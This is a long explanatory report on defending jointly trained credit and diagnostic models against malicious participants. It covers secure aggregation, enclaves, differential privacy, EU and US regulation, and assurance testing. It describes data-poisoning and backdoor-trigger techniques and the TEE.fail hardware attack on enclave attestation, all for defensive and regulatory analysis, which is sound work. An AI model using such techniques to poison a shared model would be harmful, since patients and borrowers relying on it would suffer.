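*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the coordinator must prove that it applied the agreed rule to every valid update. Members can check the proof without seeing each other's updates, but the coordinator sees all of them. The method therefore suits a consortium that worries more about the coordinator cheating than about it learning private data from the updates.

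### Comparing updates without opening them

The median and Krum compare updates with one another, so a coordinator can't run them by testing one update at a time. Multiparty computation lets several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. A bank could split an update of 1.0 into 37.4 and −36.4 and send one part to each of two servers. Each part would be meaningless on its own, but each server could add up the parts it received from all the banks, and the two sums together would give the correct total. Comparing two hidden numbers is harder, because the servers have to exchange messages for each comparison.

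A small consortium needs far fewer comparisons than a large one. Comparing every pair of values takes 6 comparisons per parameter with four participants and 190 with twenty. For 262,000 parameters, each round takes about 1.6 million comparisons with four participants and 50 million with twenty. Krum takes less computation because it needs only one distance for each pair of participants, although each distance involves all the parameters.

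BREA, an older system that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested against their own, runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates. With 1,000 parameters, a round took about 2.7 seconds for 50 participants and more than three minutes for 250. That is easily fast enough for twenty banks with a small model. But BREA reveals the distances between all the updates, and the coordinator might be able to tell from them which banks have similar customers.

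Other designs divide the work among several servers. *PRoVeFL* (2026) splits each encrypted update among them and applies robust rules such as FLTrust to the encrypted parts. In *PRECAD* (2021), the servers use shares of each update to check that it is within a size limit, and differential privacy limits what the total reveals.

If the servers in such a scheme secretly pool their shares, they can read the updates. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set up servers that would not collude, even when an outside non-profit ran one. Banks may find this easier than technology companies do, because a credit bureau, a payment network and a university could each run a server.

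The new model can reveal an update that the servers kept hidden. Krum selects one participant's update each round, so anyone who subtracts the old model from the new one recovers that update. The size-weighted median would expose the largest skin-lesion centre's update in the same way. Rules that average several updates reveal less.

### Enclaves and attestation

Trusted execution environments, or enclaves, like those in the FeTS network can hide a program's data even from the people who run the computer. Through remote attestation, the processor can also sign a statement identifying the program running inside the enclave. A bank checks whether this is the program the consortium approved. If it is, the bank encrypts its update so that only the enclave can decrypt it, then sends it.

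Inside the enclave, the program reads the updates as ordinary numbers, so it can calculate a median or test each update on trusted records, then release only the new model. Participants don't have to compute proofs, and sorting four or twenty values per parameter takes a server little computation. For a large image model, an enclave may be the only practical way to combine hidden updates with the stronger defences.

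The participants have to trust the chip maker, the approved program and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted the secret keys used in Intel's attestation. A coordinator with such a key could vouch for an enclave that did not exist and read every update.

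An outside hacker would find this difficult without access to the hardware. But the coordinator, which the enclave is supposed to keep out, may have the server in its own building. A neutral data centre could host the server instead, though the participants would then have to trust the data centre.

### Correct training on false records

A proof of correct calculation doesn't prove that the records were true. A bank can mark fraudulent payments as genuine, follow every step of the agreed training and produce a valid proof, because its update is within the limit. A more ambitious proof that the bank carried out a training step correctly would also pass, and so would an attestation from an enclave at the bank.

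Lycklama and colleagues tested how well a size limit on updates stops backdoors. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one of the 30 participants in each round was malicious. Its attempts to make the model read ordinary sevens as ones succeeded more than 95% of the time without the limit and less than 10% with it. But when it targeted only sevens written in the European style, which were rare in the data, the backdoor reached 50% success after 75 rounds despite the limit. A rare backdoor in a photograph classifier took 500 rounds to reach 50%.

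An attacker can make common images rare by adding an artificial mark. Adding a pattern of pixels to ordinary images of the digit seven raised the backdoor's success by more than 85% under the limit. The bright square in the corner of a scan is this kind of trigger.

Lycklama and colleagues consider persistent attacks unlikely among phones, because the server picks them at random. A hospital, however, takes part in every round and makes up more of the group, so one malicious hospital in a group of four is 25% of the participants. In the experiments, when 26.7% of the participants in each round were malicious, even the backdoor for ordinary sevens worked more than half the time despite the limit. The experiments also found little difference between attackers who falsified their updates and attackers who only corrupted their records.

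Commitments could still help an investigation afterwards. A consortium could require each hospital to commit to its training records at the start and prove that it computed every update from them. The hospital then couldn't switch records during training, and an auditor with legal access could later compare the committed records with the original charts. Proving a whole training run would probably take far more computation than proving that an update is within a size limit, so this is most realistic for small models.

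### How privacy noise weakens robust rules

Even when the updates stay hidden, the finished model can reveal facts about the records. Differential privacy limits this. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two collections of data D and D′ that differ in one contribution, and for any set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

In differential privacy, a small ε means that the results would be almost equally likely without a given contribution, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The contribution can be one patient's record or everything a hospital supplies. Protecting a whole hospital's contribution covers all its patients at once but requires much more noise.

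To protect a whole contribution, a participant usually shortens its update to a maximum length C and then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter. In a model with d parameters, the noise has a typical length of

$$\sigma C\sqrt{d}$$

With σ = 0.2, the noise is as long as the longest permitted update for a model with 25 parameters and 20 times as long for one with 10,000. Averaging n updates divides the noise by √n, which is 100 for 10,000 phones but only 2 for four hospitals.

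Noise is a particular problem for robust rules, because they recognise bad updates by their distance from the others. If noise scatters the honest updates, a malicious one can be further from the correct value without standing out. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that when noise is simply added to standard robust training, the guarantees weaken as the model grows, and concluded that the combination was impractical for large models.

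Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* that any method that protects privacy and withstands malicious participants must lose some accuracy. They also designed a robust rule that copes better with large models. One reason for the loss may be that the noise added for privacy increases the disagreement between honest hospitals, which raises the minimum error in the group's theorem on hospitals with differing patients.

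In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, Srikumar Nayak simulated 20 institutions training a model together for 60 rounds on artificial records. About 30% of the records belonged to the minority class, which represented fraud or illness. Five of the institutions were hostile and reversed and doubled their updates before sending them. For each parameter, the trimmed mean dropped the six highest and six lowest values and averaged the remaining eight.

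| Training method | Accuracy | F1, minority class |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Plain average, attacked | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Plain average with noise, attacked | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Trimmed mean, attacked | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Trimmed mean with noise, attacked | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The trimmed mean recovered about half of the F1 score lost to the attack, but adding noise removed most of that gain. Nayak emphasises that the resulting score, 0.119, is still about four times that of plain averaging. But the model with both protections was too inaccurate for any bank or hospital to use. It was right less often than a model that put every case in the majority class, which would be right about 70% of the time.

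The data are synthetic, so the size of the effect could be quite different with real records. The privacy claim has a more serious problem. Nayak estimates the privacy loss as

$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{q}{\sigma}\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where T is the number of rounds and q is the probability that a participant takes part in a given round. With q = 1/20, σ = 0.2, T = 60 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 9.3. But all 20 institutions send an update in every round of the algorithm, so q should be 1. The formula then gives about 186, which is no meaningful protection, because e^186 is a number with 81 digits. The formula also leaves out a term that becomes large at this noise level, and standard accounting gives more than 900. Nayak does say that the formula is only for interpretation and that a real system should use a precise calculation.

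Reaching 9.3 without sampling would take at least 20 times as much noise. Nayak tested up to nine times as much and found that the advantage of trimming shrank as the noise grew. In this simulation, the institutions lost most of their protection against the attack while gaining almost no formal privacy.

Protecting individual patients takes less noise, because one patient has only a small effect on a hospital's update. Hospitals with fewer patients need more noise. In the heart-disease federation, Switzerland has 30 training patients and Cleveland has 199, so Switzerland would need between six and seven times as much noise in its update for the same guarantee. The extra noise would make Switzerland's already unusual updates look even more like an attack.

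## Legal duties for jointly trained credit and diagnostic models

Nearly every defence against a malicious participant reduces accuracy, weakens privacy or adds computing time, so a consortium will want to know how much protection the law requires. That depends on what the model does and where people use it. Suppose five lenders train a credit score together on their own borrowers' repayment records, and six hospitals together train a model to find tumours on scans. In the EU, binding rules for both kinds of model take effect in 2027 and 2028. In the United States, most of what regulators have written about such models is non-binding guidance.

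### Credit scores are high-risk but fraud detectors are not

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its most detailed duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the current text.

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include evaluating the creditworthiness or establishing the credit score of individuals, rather than companies. According to the Act's preamble, these scores can determine whether someone gets money, housing or a phone contract, and can lead to discrimination.

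The five lenders couldn't easily avoid this classification, because a credit score profiles people by using personal data to predict how they will behave financially. The developer of a listed system may argue that it is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for example if it only does preparatory work for an assessment, but this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The classification covers scores for natural persons, not companies, so WeBank's ratings of small enterprises might not be high-risk in the EU unless the borrower is a sole trader.

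The same entry in Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. A fraud detector that rival banks train together would therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, including the duty to guard against poisoned training data. The classification depends on the harm a system could do to people's health, safety or rights, so it doesn't take into account that criminals have more to gain from corrupting a fraud detector than from corrupting most credit scores. A detector of fraudulent loan applications, like the one the Turkish banks are developing, would probably qualify for the exception in the EU, even though a false alarm could lead a bank to refuse an honest applicant a loan.

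### A diagnostic model is a medical device

The EU's AI Act covers the hospitals' model through existing product law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU laws, and that product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. These laws include the regulations on medical devices and laboratory diagnostics, and most software that helps doctors diagnose disease needs such an assessment. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which would help a project like EXAM, but only until doctors used the model to treat patients.

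The high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scores from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The lenders now have until 2 December 2027 and the hospitals until 2 August 2028.

The hospitals also can't be sure exactly which duties they will have. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including its requirements on data, robustness and cybersecurity.

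### Which institution is the provider?

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. These definitions work well for a company that builds a product and sells it to a bank, but they are harder to apply to a consortium. The Act has no specific rule for institutions that train a model together. The table gives the most natural reading of the definitions for several arrangements.

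| Arrangement | Likely provider | Likely deployers |
|---|---|---|
| A credit bureau coordinates the training and supplies the score under its own name | The credit bureau | The five lenders |
| The lenders set up a joint company to develop and supply the score | The joint company | The five lenders |
| Each lender puts the finished score into service under its own name | Each of the five lenders | The same five lenders |
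| One hospital leads the project and supplies the model under its own name | The lead hospital | All six hospitals |

If five lenders each use the same model under their own names, it could have five providers. Each would be responsible for the quality of all the training data, including its four competitors' records, which it may not see. The lenders would do better to choose one provider before training starts and give it the powers it needs to carry out its duties.

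A participant can also become a provider later by substantially modifying the model. A hospital might do this without realising it if it kept training the model on its own patients' data after the official assessment. Changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so the hospitals should include a plan there for retraining the model without a compromised member. A participant can also become a provider by changing the model's purpose. For example, a bank that started using the shared fraud detector to score loan applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system.

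Some participants contribute to a model without supplying or using it, as the phone company does when it helps a lender predict defaults. The Act has no separate role for them. The closest rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and third parties that supply components, services or processes for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. An embedding or an update is arguably a component, and local training arguably a service. If so, a contract that gives the provider no means of checking a participant's work could put the provider in breach of the Act.

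Deployers must monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. A hospital that discovered that an intruder had altered its training records might therefore have to report this, even if its contract with the other hospitals didn't require it. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

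### Good data that the provider may not see

Article 10 of the Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must have suitable procedures for managing the data, covering matters such as their origin, labelling, cleaning, possible biases and gaps.

Article 10 doesn't require the provider to look at every record itself. It also allows several datasets to meet the standard in combination, so a hospital with no images of a rare tumour can take part if the other hospitals have enough. A provider could write a common labelling protocol, as the FeTS organisers did, and have every hospital run the same checks on its own records and report the results. A dishonest hospital could report false results, so the contract could give an independent doctor the right to visit each hospital and recheck a random sample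 of labels against the original charts. This would reveal widespread mislabelling, but it could easily miss a small number of images with a backdoor trigger.

European data-protection authorities recognise the problem. AEPD and EDPS (2025), respectively the Spanish data-protection agency and the authority that supervises the EU's own institutions, conclude that federations need special procedures for data quality, and describe three kinds of check:

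- The coordinator can ask for statistics about each participant's data. AEPD and EDPS suggest that similarity between datasets gives some assurance of quality, but an honest hospital with unusual patients would look worse on this measure.
- The coordinator can test whether an update improves the joint model, much as Molodtsov and colleagues did with electrocardiograms.
- The coordinator can measure how far local training moves the model's parameters. AEPD and EDPS acknowledge that a large change may be a good sign when participants have similar data and a bad one when they don't.

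A provider that used all three checks would be reasonably well protected against an honest mistake like the one at Site 48, but less so against a participant trying to deceive it.

### Whether a member counts as a third party

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning, among other attacks. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing malicious participants, but its wording is poorly suited to joint training.

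The general cybersecurity rule concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Unlike an intruder who breaks into a hospital's network, a hospital that has signed the contract and has permission to send updates may not count as an unauthorised third party. A provider could therefore argue that it only has to keep outsiders out, and that encrypted connections and identity checks are enough.

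That argument is probably wrong. The list of attacks includes poisoning without limiting who carries it out, and a separate paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Article 9 also requires the provider to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Researchers have studied poisoning by participants for years, so it would be hard to call it unforeseeable. No court has ruled on the question, because the duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

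The Act also uses "model poisoning" in a different sense from research on federated learning. In the Act, it means manipulating pre-trained components that developers use in training, such as an image network downloaded from a public website. A falsified update doesn't quite fit this definition, because the participant produces it during training. This may make little practical difference, since the Act's list of attacks is not exhaustive. But a provider that read the wording too literally might check the model it started from and neglect the updates.

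Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The article doesn't specify the thresholds, but harmonised standards could. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. When the Commission proposed the later dates in 2025, it cited delays in preparing the standards as a reason. Where no standard covers a requirement, the provider has to document another way of meeting it.

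### Joint responsibility for personal data

Data-protection law assigns responsibility separately from the AI Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from the French data-protection authority (CNIL), gives hospitals that share a federated learning protocol as an example of joint controllers, which fits the six hospitals almost exactly. CNIL's *AI system development* similarly treats organisations as joint controllers when they build a training dataset together for a jointly defined purpose, so the five lenders would probably qualify too.

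A consortium could have one provider under the AI Act and six joint controllers under data-protection law. A coordinator that only followed the hospitals' instructions would normally be a processor, which has fewer duties, but it would become a controller if it used the patients' data for its own purposes.

Joint controllers must agree who will carry out each duty, and patients can exercise their rights against any of them. If unlawful processing harms a patient, any hospital that is partly responsible may have to pay the full compensation. It can then recover the others' shares from them. A hospital can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. An honest hospital therefore has a legal reason to ask about the others' security, particularly if a weakness at one could expose patients' data from all six.

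The AEPD and the EDPS also warn against assuming that updates and finished models are anonymous. The controller has to assess in each case whether someone could extract personal information from them. If so, data-protection law still applies after an update leaves the hospital, and hospitals need safeguards such as secure aggregation, enclaves or added noise.

The same publication recommends detecting poisoning by looking for statistical outliers among the updates, but doesn't explain how a coordinator could do this if secure aggregation showed it only the total. It also suggests that detecting outliers is usually enough to mitigate data poisoning, which is too optimistic given how well some attacks imitate ordinary updates. The publication describes the technology and isn't official EDPS policy, but European regulators have published little else this detailed on federated learning.

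### What American bank regulators expect

For 15 years, the main American guidance on banks' models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists what else they withdrew, including 1997 guidance on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models.

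The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it would apply to the joint credit score. The agencies say that it isn't enforceable and that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

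Part of the guidance covers products from outside the bank, including "data, parameter values, or complete models". The agencies probably had commercial vendors in mind, but the description also fits joint training, where each update is a set of changes to parameter values. They accept that a bank may not receive the code or data behind an outside model. They still expect the bank to understand how the developers designed the model and what data they used, to have someone validate it, and to keep comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

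Each of the five lenders would therefore need to test the joint score on its own borrowers. The tests could show that the score works badly for one lender's customers, perhaps because a competitor inflated its record count, but they would be much less likely to reveal a backdoor. The guidance also recommends critical review by independent experts. Each lender's experts could question the choice of aggregation rule, but they couldn't examine the other lenders' records.

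The guidance doesn't mention poisoning or hostile contributors. The agencies may address these later, since they plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026).

### What the FDA asks about poisoned data

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, addresses poisoning more directly. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning as a threat, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The draft describes it as deliberately adding inauthentic or maliciously modified data. In a list of planned publications, the FDA puts the final version on its B-list, which is for lower priorities. Even final FDA guidance contains recommendations rather than binding rules, although federal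 law does require makers of internet-capable devices to show that they have processes to keep them secure.

The draft already seems to affect how the FDA reviews applications. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, reports a dramatic increase in the agency's questions about matters such as data poisoning and control over data, even for devices that don't connect to the internet. The firm gives no figures, but its account suggests that the six hospitals should prepare for such questions.

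The FDA does not appear to have published guidance specifically on federated training. A company that trained its model on one central database could describe who had access to the database and how it checked the records. The hospitals would have to answer for six separate sets of records and explain what would happen if one set were false.

The hospitals would also need permission to change the model. The National Law Review describes the FDA's final guidance of August 2025 on plans that let a manufacturer agree on future changes with the agency in advance. The hospitals could use such a plan to cover retraining without a compromised member, much as they could plan for it in the EU assessment. Without one, they might have to keep using a model they no longer trusted or wait for a new review.

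### How many hostile participants must a model withstand?

None of these laws and guidance documents specifies how many malicious participants a jointly trained model must withstand, which attacks to test, or whether the model must remain accurate for every hospital's patients or only on average.

There are good reasons to let the number of hostile participants a model must withstand depend on the context. A fixed percentage would work badly for small groups. A 10% rule would require nothing of the five lenders, because 10% of five is less than one lender. A one-third rule would require the six hospitals to withstand two attackers, and Allouah and colleagues' theorem rules out any guarantee of that if the honest hospitals' data differ too much. Some federations would therefore find the rule mathematically impossible to meet. Even a rule about a single hostile participant would have very different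 effects in different groups, since one participant may hold most of the records.

A strict requirement could also make the model worse for patients. Some defences, such as the method in *FedSECA*, lower a model's performance considerably even when nobody attacks. Hospitals might adopt such a method to pass the test. They might also exclude a hospital with unusual patients because its updates made the test harder to pass, or give up on joint training altogether.

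Providers that can choose their own robustness thresholds can assume that every participant is honest. One consortium might test what happens when each hospital in turn becomes hostile, while another checks only that its connections are secure. Both could claim an appropriate level of robustness, and a hospital choosing between their models would have no common figure for comparing them. An official test would provide one, and would also help honest participants, who may have too little influence to insist on such a test.

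Such a test is feasible, at least for small models, and could follow Malkani's matched runs. To test one type of attack, six hospitals would need 13 training runs: one with every hospital honest, six with a different hospital absent each time, and six with a different hospital attacking each time. Each further type of attack would add six runs, and the hospitals would repeat every run to allow for chance. A large image network would need much more computing power, so the hospitals might have to test fewer attacks or use a smaller version of the model.

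The best solution is probably for regulators to prescribe a test but not a passing score. They could require every provider to report how much accuracy each participant would lose if any one of the others turned hostile, and let the intended use determine how much loss is acceptable. Losing five points of accuracy might be tolerable when a radiologist also reads every scan, but not when a lender rejects applicants automatically. The AI Act already requires instructions for use to include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, so a harmonised standard could add this test without new legislation. The standard would need regular revision, because developers would learn to defend against the attacks it specifies and attackers would look for others. Testing one hostile participant at a time would not measure the damage two could do by colluding, and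 in a group of five lenders, two would be 40% of the members.

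## What reliability assurance would have to show

A test in which each member in turn acts maliciously would provide only part of the evidence a hospital needs before it relies on a shared model. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. They break the overall conclusion into smaller claims and attach evidence to each, so readers can see which claims are weak.

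Suppose six hospitals have trained a model to find tumours on scans, and a radiologist also reads every scan. The hospitals hold 30, 20, 16, 14, 12 and 8% of the training records. They would need to support six claims:

- The members and their computer systems are who and what they say they are.
- A stated set of hospitals can turn hostile without causing more than a stated amount of harm.
- That limit holds at every hospital, not only on average.
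- The consortium notices when something goes wrong.
- It can remove a bad contribution.
- Somebody checks the coordinator too.

Lenders with a joint credit score would need to support the same claims, but some of the evidence would be different.

### Who sends the updates

The claim about identity is the easiest to support. Each hospital can sign its updates with a private cryptographic key, and the coordinator can reject anything without a valid signature. Someone from the consortium can visit each site to set up the keys in person. Hospitals that train inside enclaves can also attest to the program they run.

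This evidence covers only keys and programs, so a rogue technician or an intruder on the hospital's own machine would still pass the checks. The hospitals should therefore claim only that the updates come from the six members' systems. The rest of the case has to account for the possibility that one of those systems is under malicious control.

A lender has to keep making these checks on its suppliers for as long as it uses the score, not only during training.

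### Which hospitals can turn hostile

An assurance that the model withstands one or two hostile hospitals would also have to state what share of the records those hospitals hold. In the example, a single attacker could hold from 8% to 30% of the records, and a pair could hold from 20% to 50%.

Malkani tested every pair of skin-lesion centres as attackers. With equal-weight centred clipping, accuracy fell by an average of 19.1 points when the pair included the largest centre and by 6.9 points when it did not. In both cases, the attack itself caused 6.2 points of the fall, and losing the two centres' honest data caused the rest. These averages exclude the attack that stays within the normal spread of honest updates.

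If the six hospitals got similar results, they could not truthfully promise that an attack would never lower the model's score by more than five points. They could run matched tests on their own model and state a limit for each hospital and each of the 15 pairs. For the two largest hospitals together, they might have to admit that they can't give a useful limit. This evidence would be fairly strong for a small model and the attacks they tried. It would be much weaker for a large image network if the hospitals could train it only a few times.

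A limit on lost accuracy doesn't cover backdoors, which can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. The hospitals could guard against backdoors by having separately trained models vote, which can guarantee that a limited number of malicious participants can't change a given prediction.

When a lender's suppliers hold different facts about the same borrowers, the lender would have to name each supplier and report how many loan decisions that supplier could reverse by sending false data. The share of records a supplier holds does not indicate this risk.

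### Measuring the harm at each hospital

An average can hide serious harm at one site. On the breast-cancer data, Malkani found an attack that raised the overall score by 7.4 points under Krum and by 1.0 to 2.9 points under every other aggregation rule, while the worst-served honest region lost 2.9 to 8.8 points. A consortium that watched only the average would have mistaken this attack for an improvement. Malkani calls the result a remark rather than a finding because one region had only four deaths in its test data.

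The smallest hospitals are the hardest to check. The Swiss heart-disease site has 16 test patients, so one patient's result changes the accuracy measured there by more than six points, and no test on those patients could confirm a five-point limit.

Suppose a hospital tests two models, one trained with an attacker and one without, on the same n patients and finds them equally accurate. If q is the share of patients on whom exactly one of the models is right, the 95% upper bound on the true loss is about

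$$1.645\sqrt{q/n}$$

If q is 10%, the bound is 5.2 points for 100 patients and 2.6 points for 400. A hospital would need about 110 test patients to support a five-point limit, even if it observed no loss.

### What 300 clean tests support

Some failures are so serious that the hospitals would want to see none in testing, such as missing a large tumour. If the model fails on a fraction p of these cases, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

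$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 tests, the bound is 1%, so a result with no failures supports the claim that the model fails on fewer than 1% of such cases, not that it never fails. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and a claim of "below 0.1%" would need about 3,000 tests with no failures.

The tests have to be independent. Twenty slices from one patient's scan are closer to one test than to twenty. Malkani also found 49 pairs of identical images in the skin-lesion collection, 17 of which were split between the training and test data. Removing those 17 test images changed the no-attack results by less than 0.16 points, but a larger overlap would let a model pass by memorizing the answers.

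The bound also applies only to the kind of patients in the test. If the 300 cases came equally from six hospitals, each would have 50, enough only to show that the failure rate at any one of them is below 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% at all six, the consortium would need about 480 tests without a failure at each hospital, because six bounds give six chances of being wrong. If one scan in 100 shows a large tumour, each hospital would have to go through about 48,000 scans to find enough cases.

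Lenders usually have more cases, but a recession can make thousands of borrowers default together, so the outcomes aren't independent.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

Even 3,000 clean tests would provide little evidence about a backdoor. The bound depends on future cases arriving in the same way as the test cases, but someone who knows the trigger can deliberately add it to a scan.

A trigger of three by three pixels, each black or white, can have 512 patterns and 49,284 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 25 million combinations. If only one of them activates the backdoor, a tester who tries 300 at random has about one chance in 84,000 of finding it. The attacker needs only one working combination, but 300 clean results would correctly show only that fewer than 1% of the combinations work, which could still mean almost 250,000.

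This example somewhat overstates how hard the search is, since patterns close to the real trigger may also work. But a real trigger could be larger, fainter or a natural feature of some scans. The hospitals therefore need either a guarantee that holds for any input, such as one based on a sufficiently one-sided vote, or testers who search for weaknesses instead of sampling inputs at random.

### An attack or unusual patients

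The claim that the consortium notices malicious updates is hard to support because honest hospitals also send unusual updates. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the participants' models agreed, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average was 0.99 when every participant had a similar mix of images and 0.89 when the mixes differed. Malicious updates are harder to separate from honest ones when the mixes differ.

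Romandini and colleagues also tested the effect of expelling an honest participant by mistake. In a group of ten with differing data, accuracy on the expelled participant's images fell from 91% to 80%, while accuracy on the general test set fell from 75% to 74%. The researchers call the damage limited and recoverable. Some of the 11-point fall is harmless, because the model had trained on those images and was still more accurate on them than on new ones. But four attackers were still in the group, and a hospital whose patients are unlike any other participant's could lose more accuracy.

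Checking a hospital's records can help distinguish false labels from unusual patients when its model updates can't, because the unusual patients' labels will still match their original charts. But if a doctor checked a random sample of 300 records and found no false labels, the doctor could conclude only that fewer than 1% of the hospital's labels were false, with 95% confidence. In a hospital with 5,000 training records, nearly 50 labels could still be false. If someone had altered only ten, the sample would miss all of them 54% of the time.

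A false label doesn't prove malice either. The hospital's access logs may help distinguish tampering from error, because a hundred labels changed from one account in a single night need a different explanation from a coding error present since the first day. Lenders' labels are easier to check, since their repayment records should match their audited accounts.

### Going back or starting again

If a contribution turns out to be bad, the simplest remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model. A network with 25 million parameters takes up about 100 megabytes, so a coordinator can store the versions from 100 rounds in 10 gigabytes. If an intruder started sending false updates in round 60, the hospitals can return to the model from round 59 and repeat the last 41 rounds without the compromised member. But they have to know when the false updates began. If the member was hostile from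 the start, or nobody can tell when it became compromised, the hospitals have to retrain from scratch.

Once the consortium has identified a malicious contribution, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the participant who made it. *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls retraining prohibitively expensive, but it took only about two hours and 12 minutes in the paper's experiment with ten participants and a standard image network. Six hospitals could manage that. Even a run of several days might be easier than arguing about whether a shortcut had worked. Testing the new model and, without a plan agreed in advance, getting a regulator to approve it would probably take longer than the retraining.

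Retraining fails if the consortium has found only one of two malicious participants. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poisoned data left in the training set puts the trigger back into the new model.

A lender that removes a supplier could switch to a spare model trained without that supplier's data.

### What the model loses with the hospital

Removing a hospital also removes its honest records. Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied what happens when one of four to ten organisations drops out. They trained models for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 classes instead of 10. In most experiments, the participant with the most data took part in only two rounds.

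The model improved while that participant was present, then lost most of that gain within a few rounds of the participant leaving. Taking part in the last two rounds therefore improved the final model more than taking part in the first two. If the six hospitals expelled a member early and kept training, the model would probably lose much of what it had learned about that member's patients.

Romandini and colleagues found that ordinary training after the attackers had left weakened their influence but did not eliminate it within ten rounds. A consortium therefore can't rely on expelling a malicious hospital and waiting for its influence to fade.

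A departure can also make the joint model look more accurate than it is. Each participant tests the model on its own data, so a departing member takes its test cases with it. Stricker and colleagues found that the remaining participants' scores were too optimistic when the participants' data differed strongly. Suppose the tumour model is right for 90% of patients at five hospitals but only 60% at the expelled one, which has a fifth of all test patients. The average across all patients is 84%, but the remaining hospitals would report 90%.

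This bias did not appear on CIFAR-100 when the participants' data differed less. The departure reduced the test set from 4,311 images to 1,850, but every class was still represented, so the score hardly changed.

A departure does less harm to a federation if other members have similar data, but adding members doesn't guarantee this. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the departed participant's results and everyone else's was widest with eight participants, because the added participants had more uneven mixes of images. The researchers also estimated each participant's Shapley value after two rounds. In all three settings, these estimates correctly identified the participant whose departure would do the most immediate damage, but they ranked the others less reliably.

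These experiments used artificially divided photographs, so their results can't be used to predict how many points six real hospitals would lose. They do suggest that verified records could be useful for more than helping the coordinator check updates. If each hospital deposited a few hundred such records with a neutral body before training, the consortium could test how well a new model works for an expelled hospital's patients without trusting that hospital.

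### Removing a contribution from a finished model

Federated unlearning is meant to remove one participant's influence without retraining the model from scratch. In one approach, the participant trains in reverse, changing the parameters to increase the model's error on the unwanted records. Without restrictions, this would also destroy what the model had learned from the other participants.

The FedCARE method removes the part of each step that would do such damage. Let g_u be the direction that increases the error on the unwanted records fastest. Let g_r be the direction that increases the error on artificial images, which the server generates from the model to represent general knowledge. The step is

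$$d=g_u-\frac{\max(0,\;g_u\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For a model with two parameters, suppose g_u = (2, 1) and g_r = (1, 0). Their dot product is 2, so the step becomes (2, 1) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The first parameter, which the general knowledge depends on, stays the same. The remaining participants then repair the model by training only its final layer for a few rounds, while the server blocks changes that lead back towards the old model.

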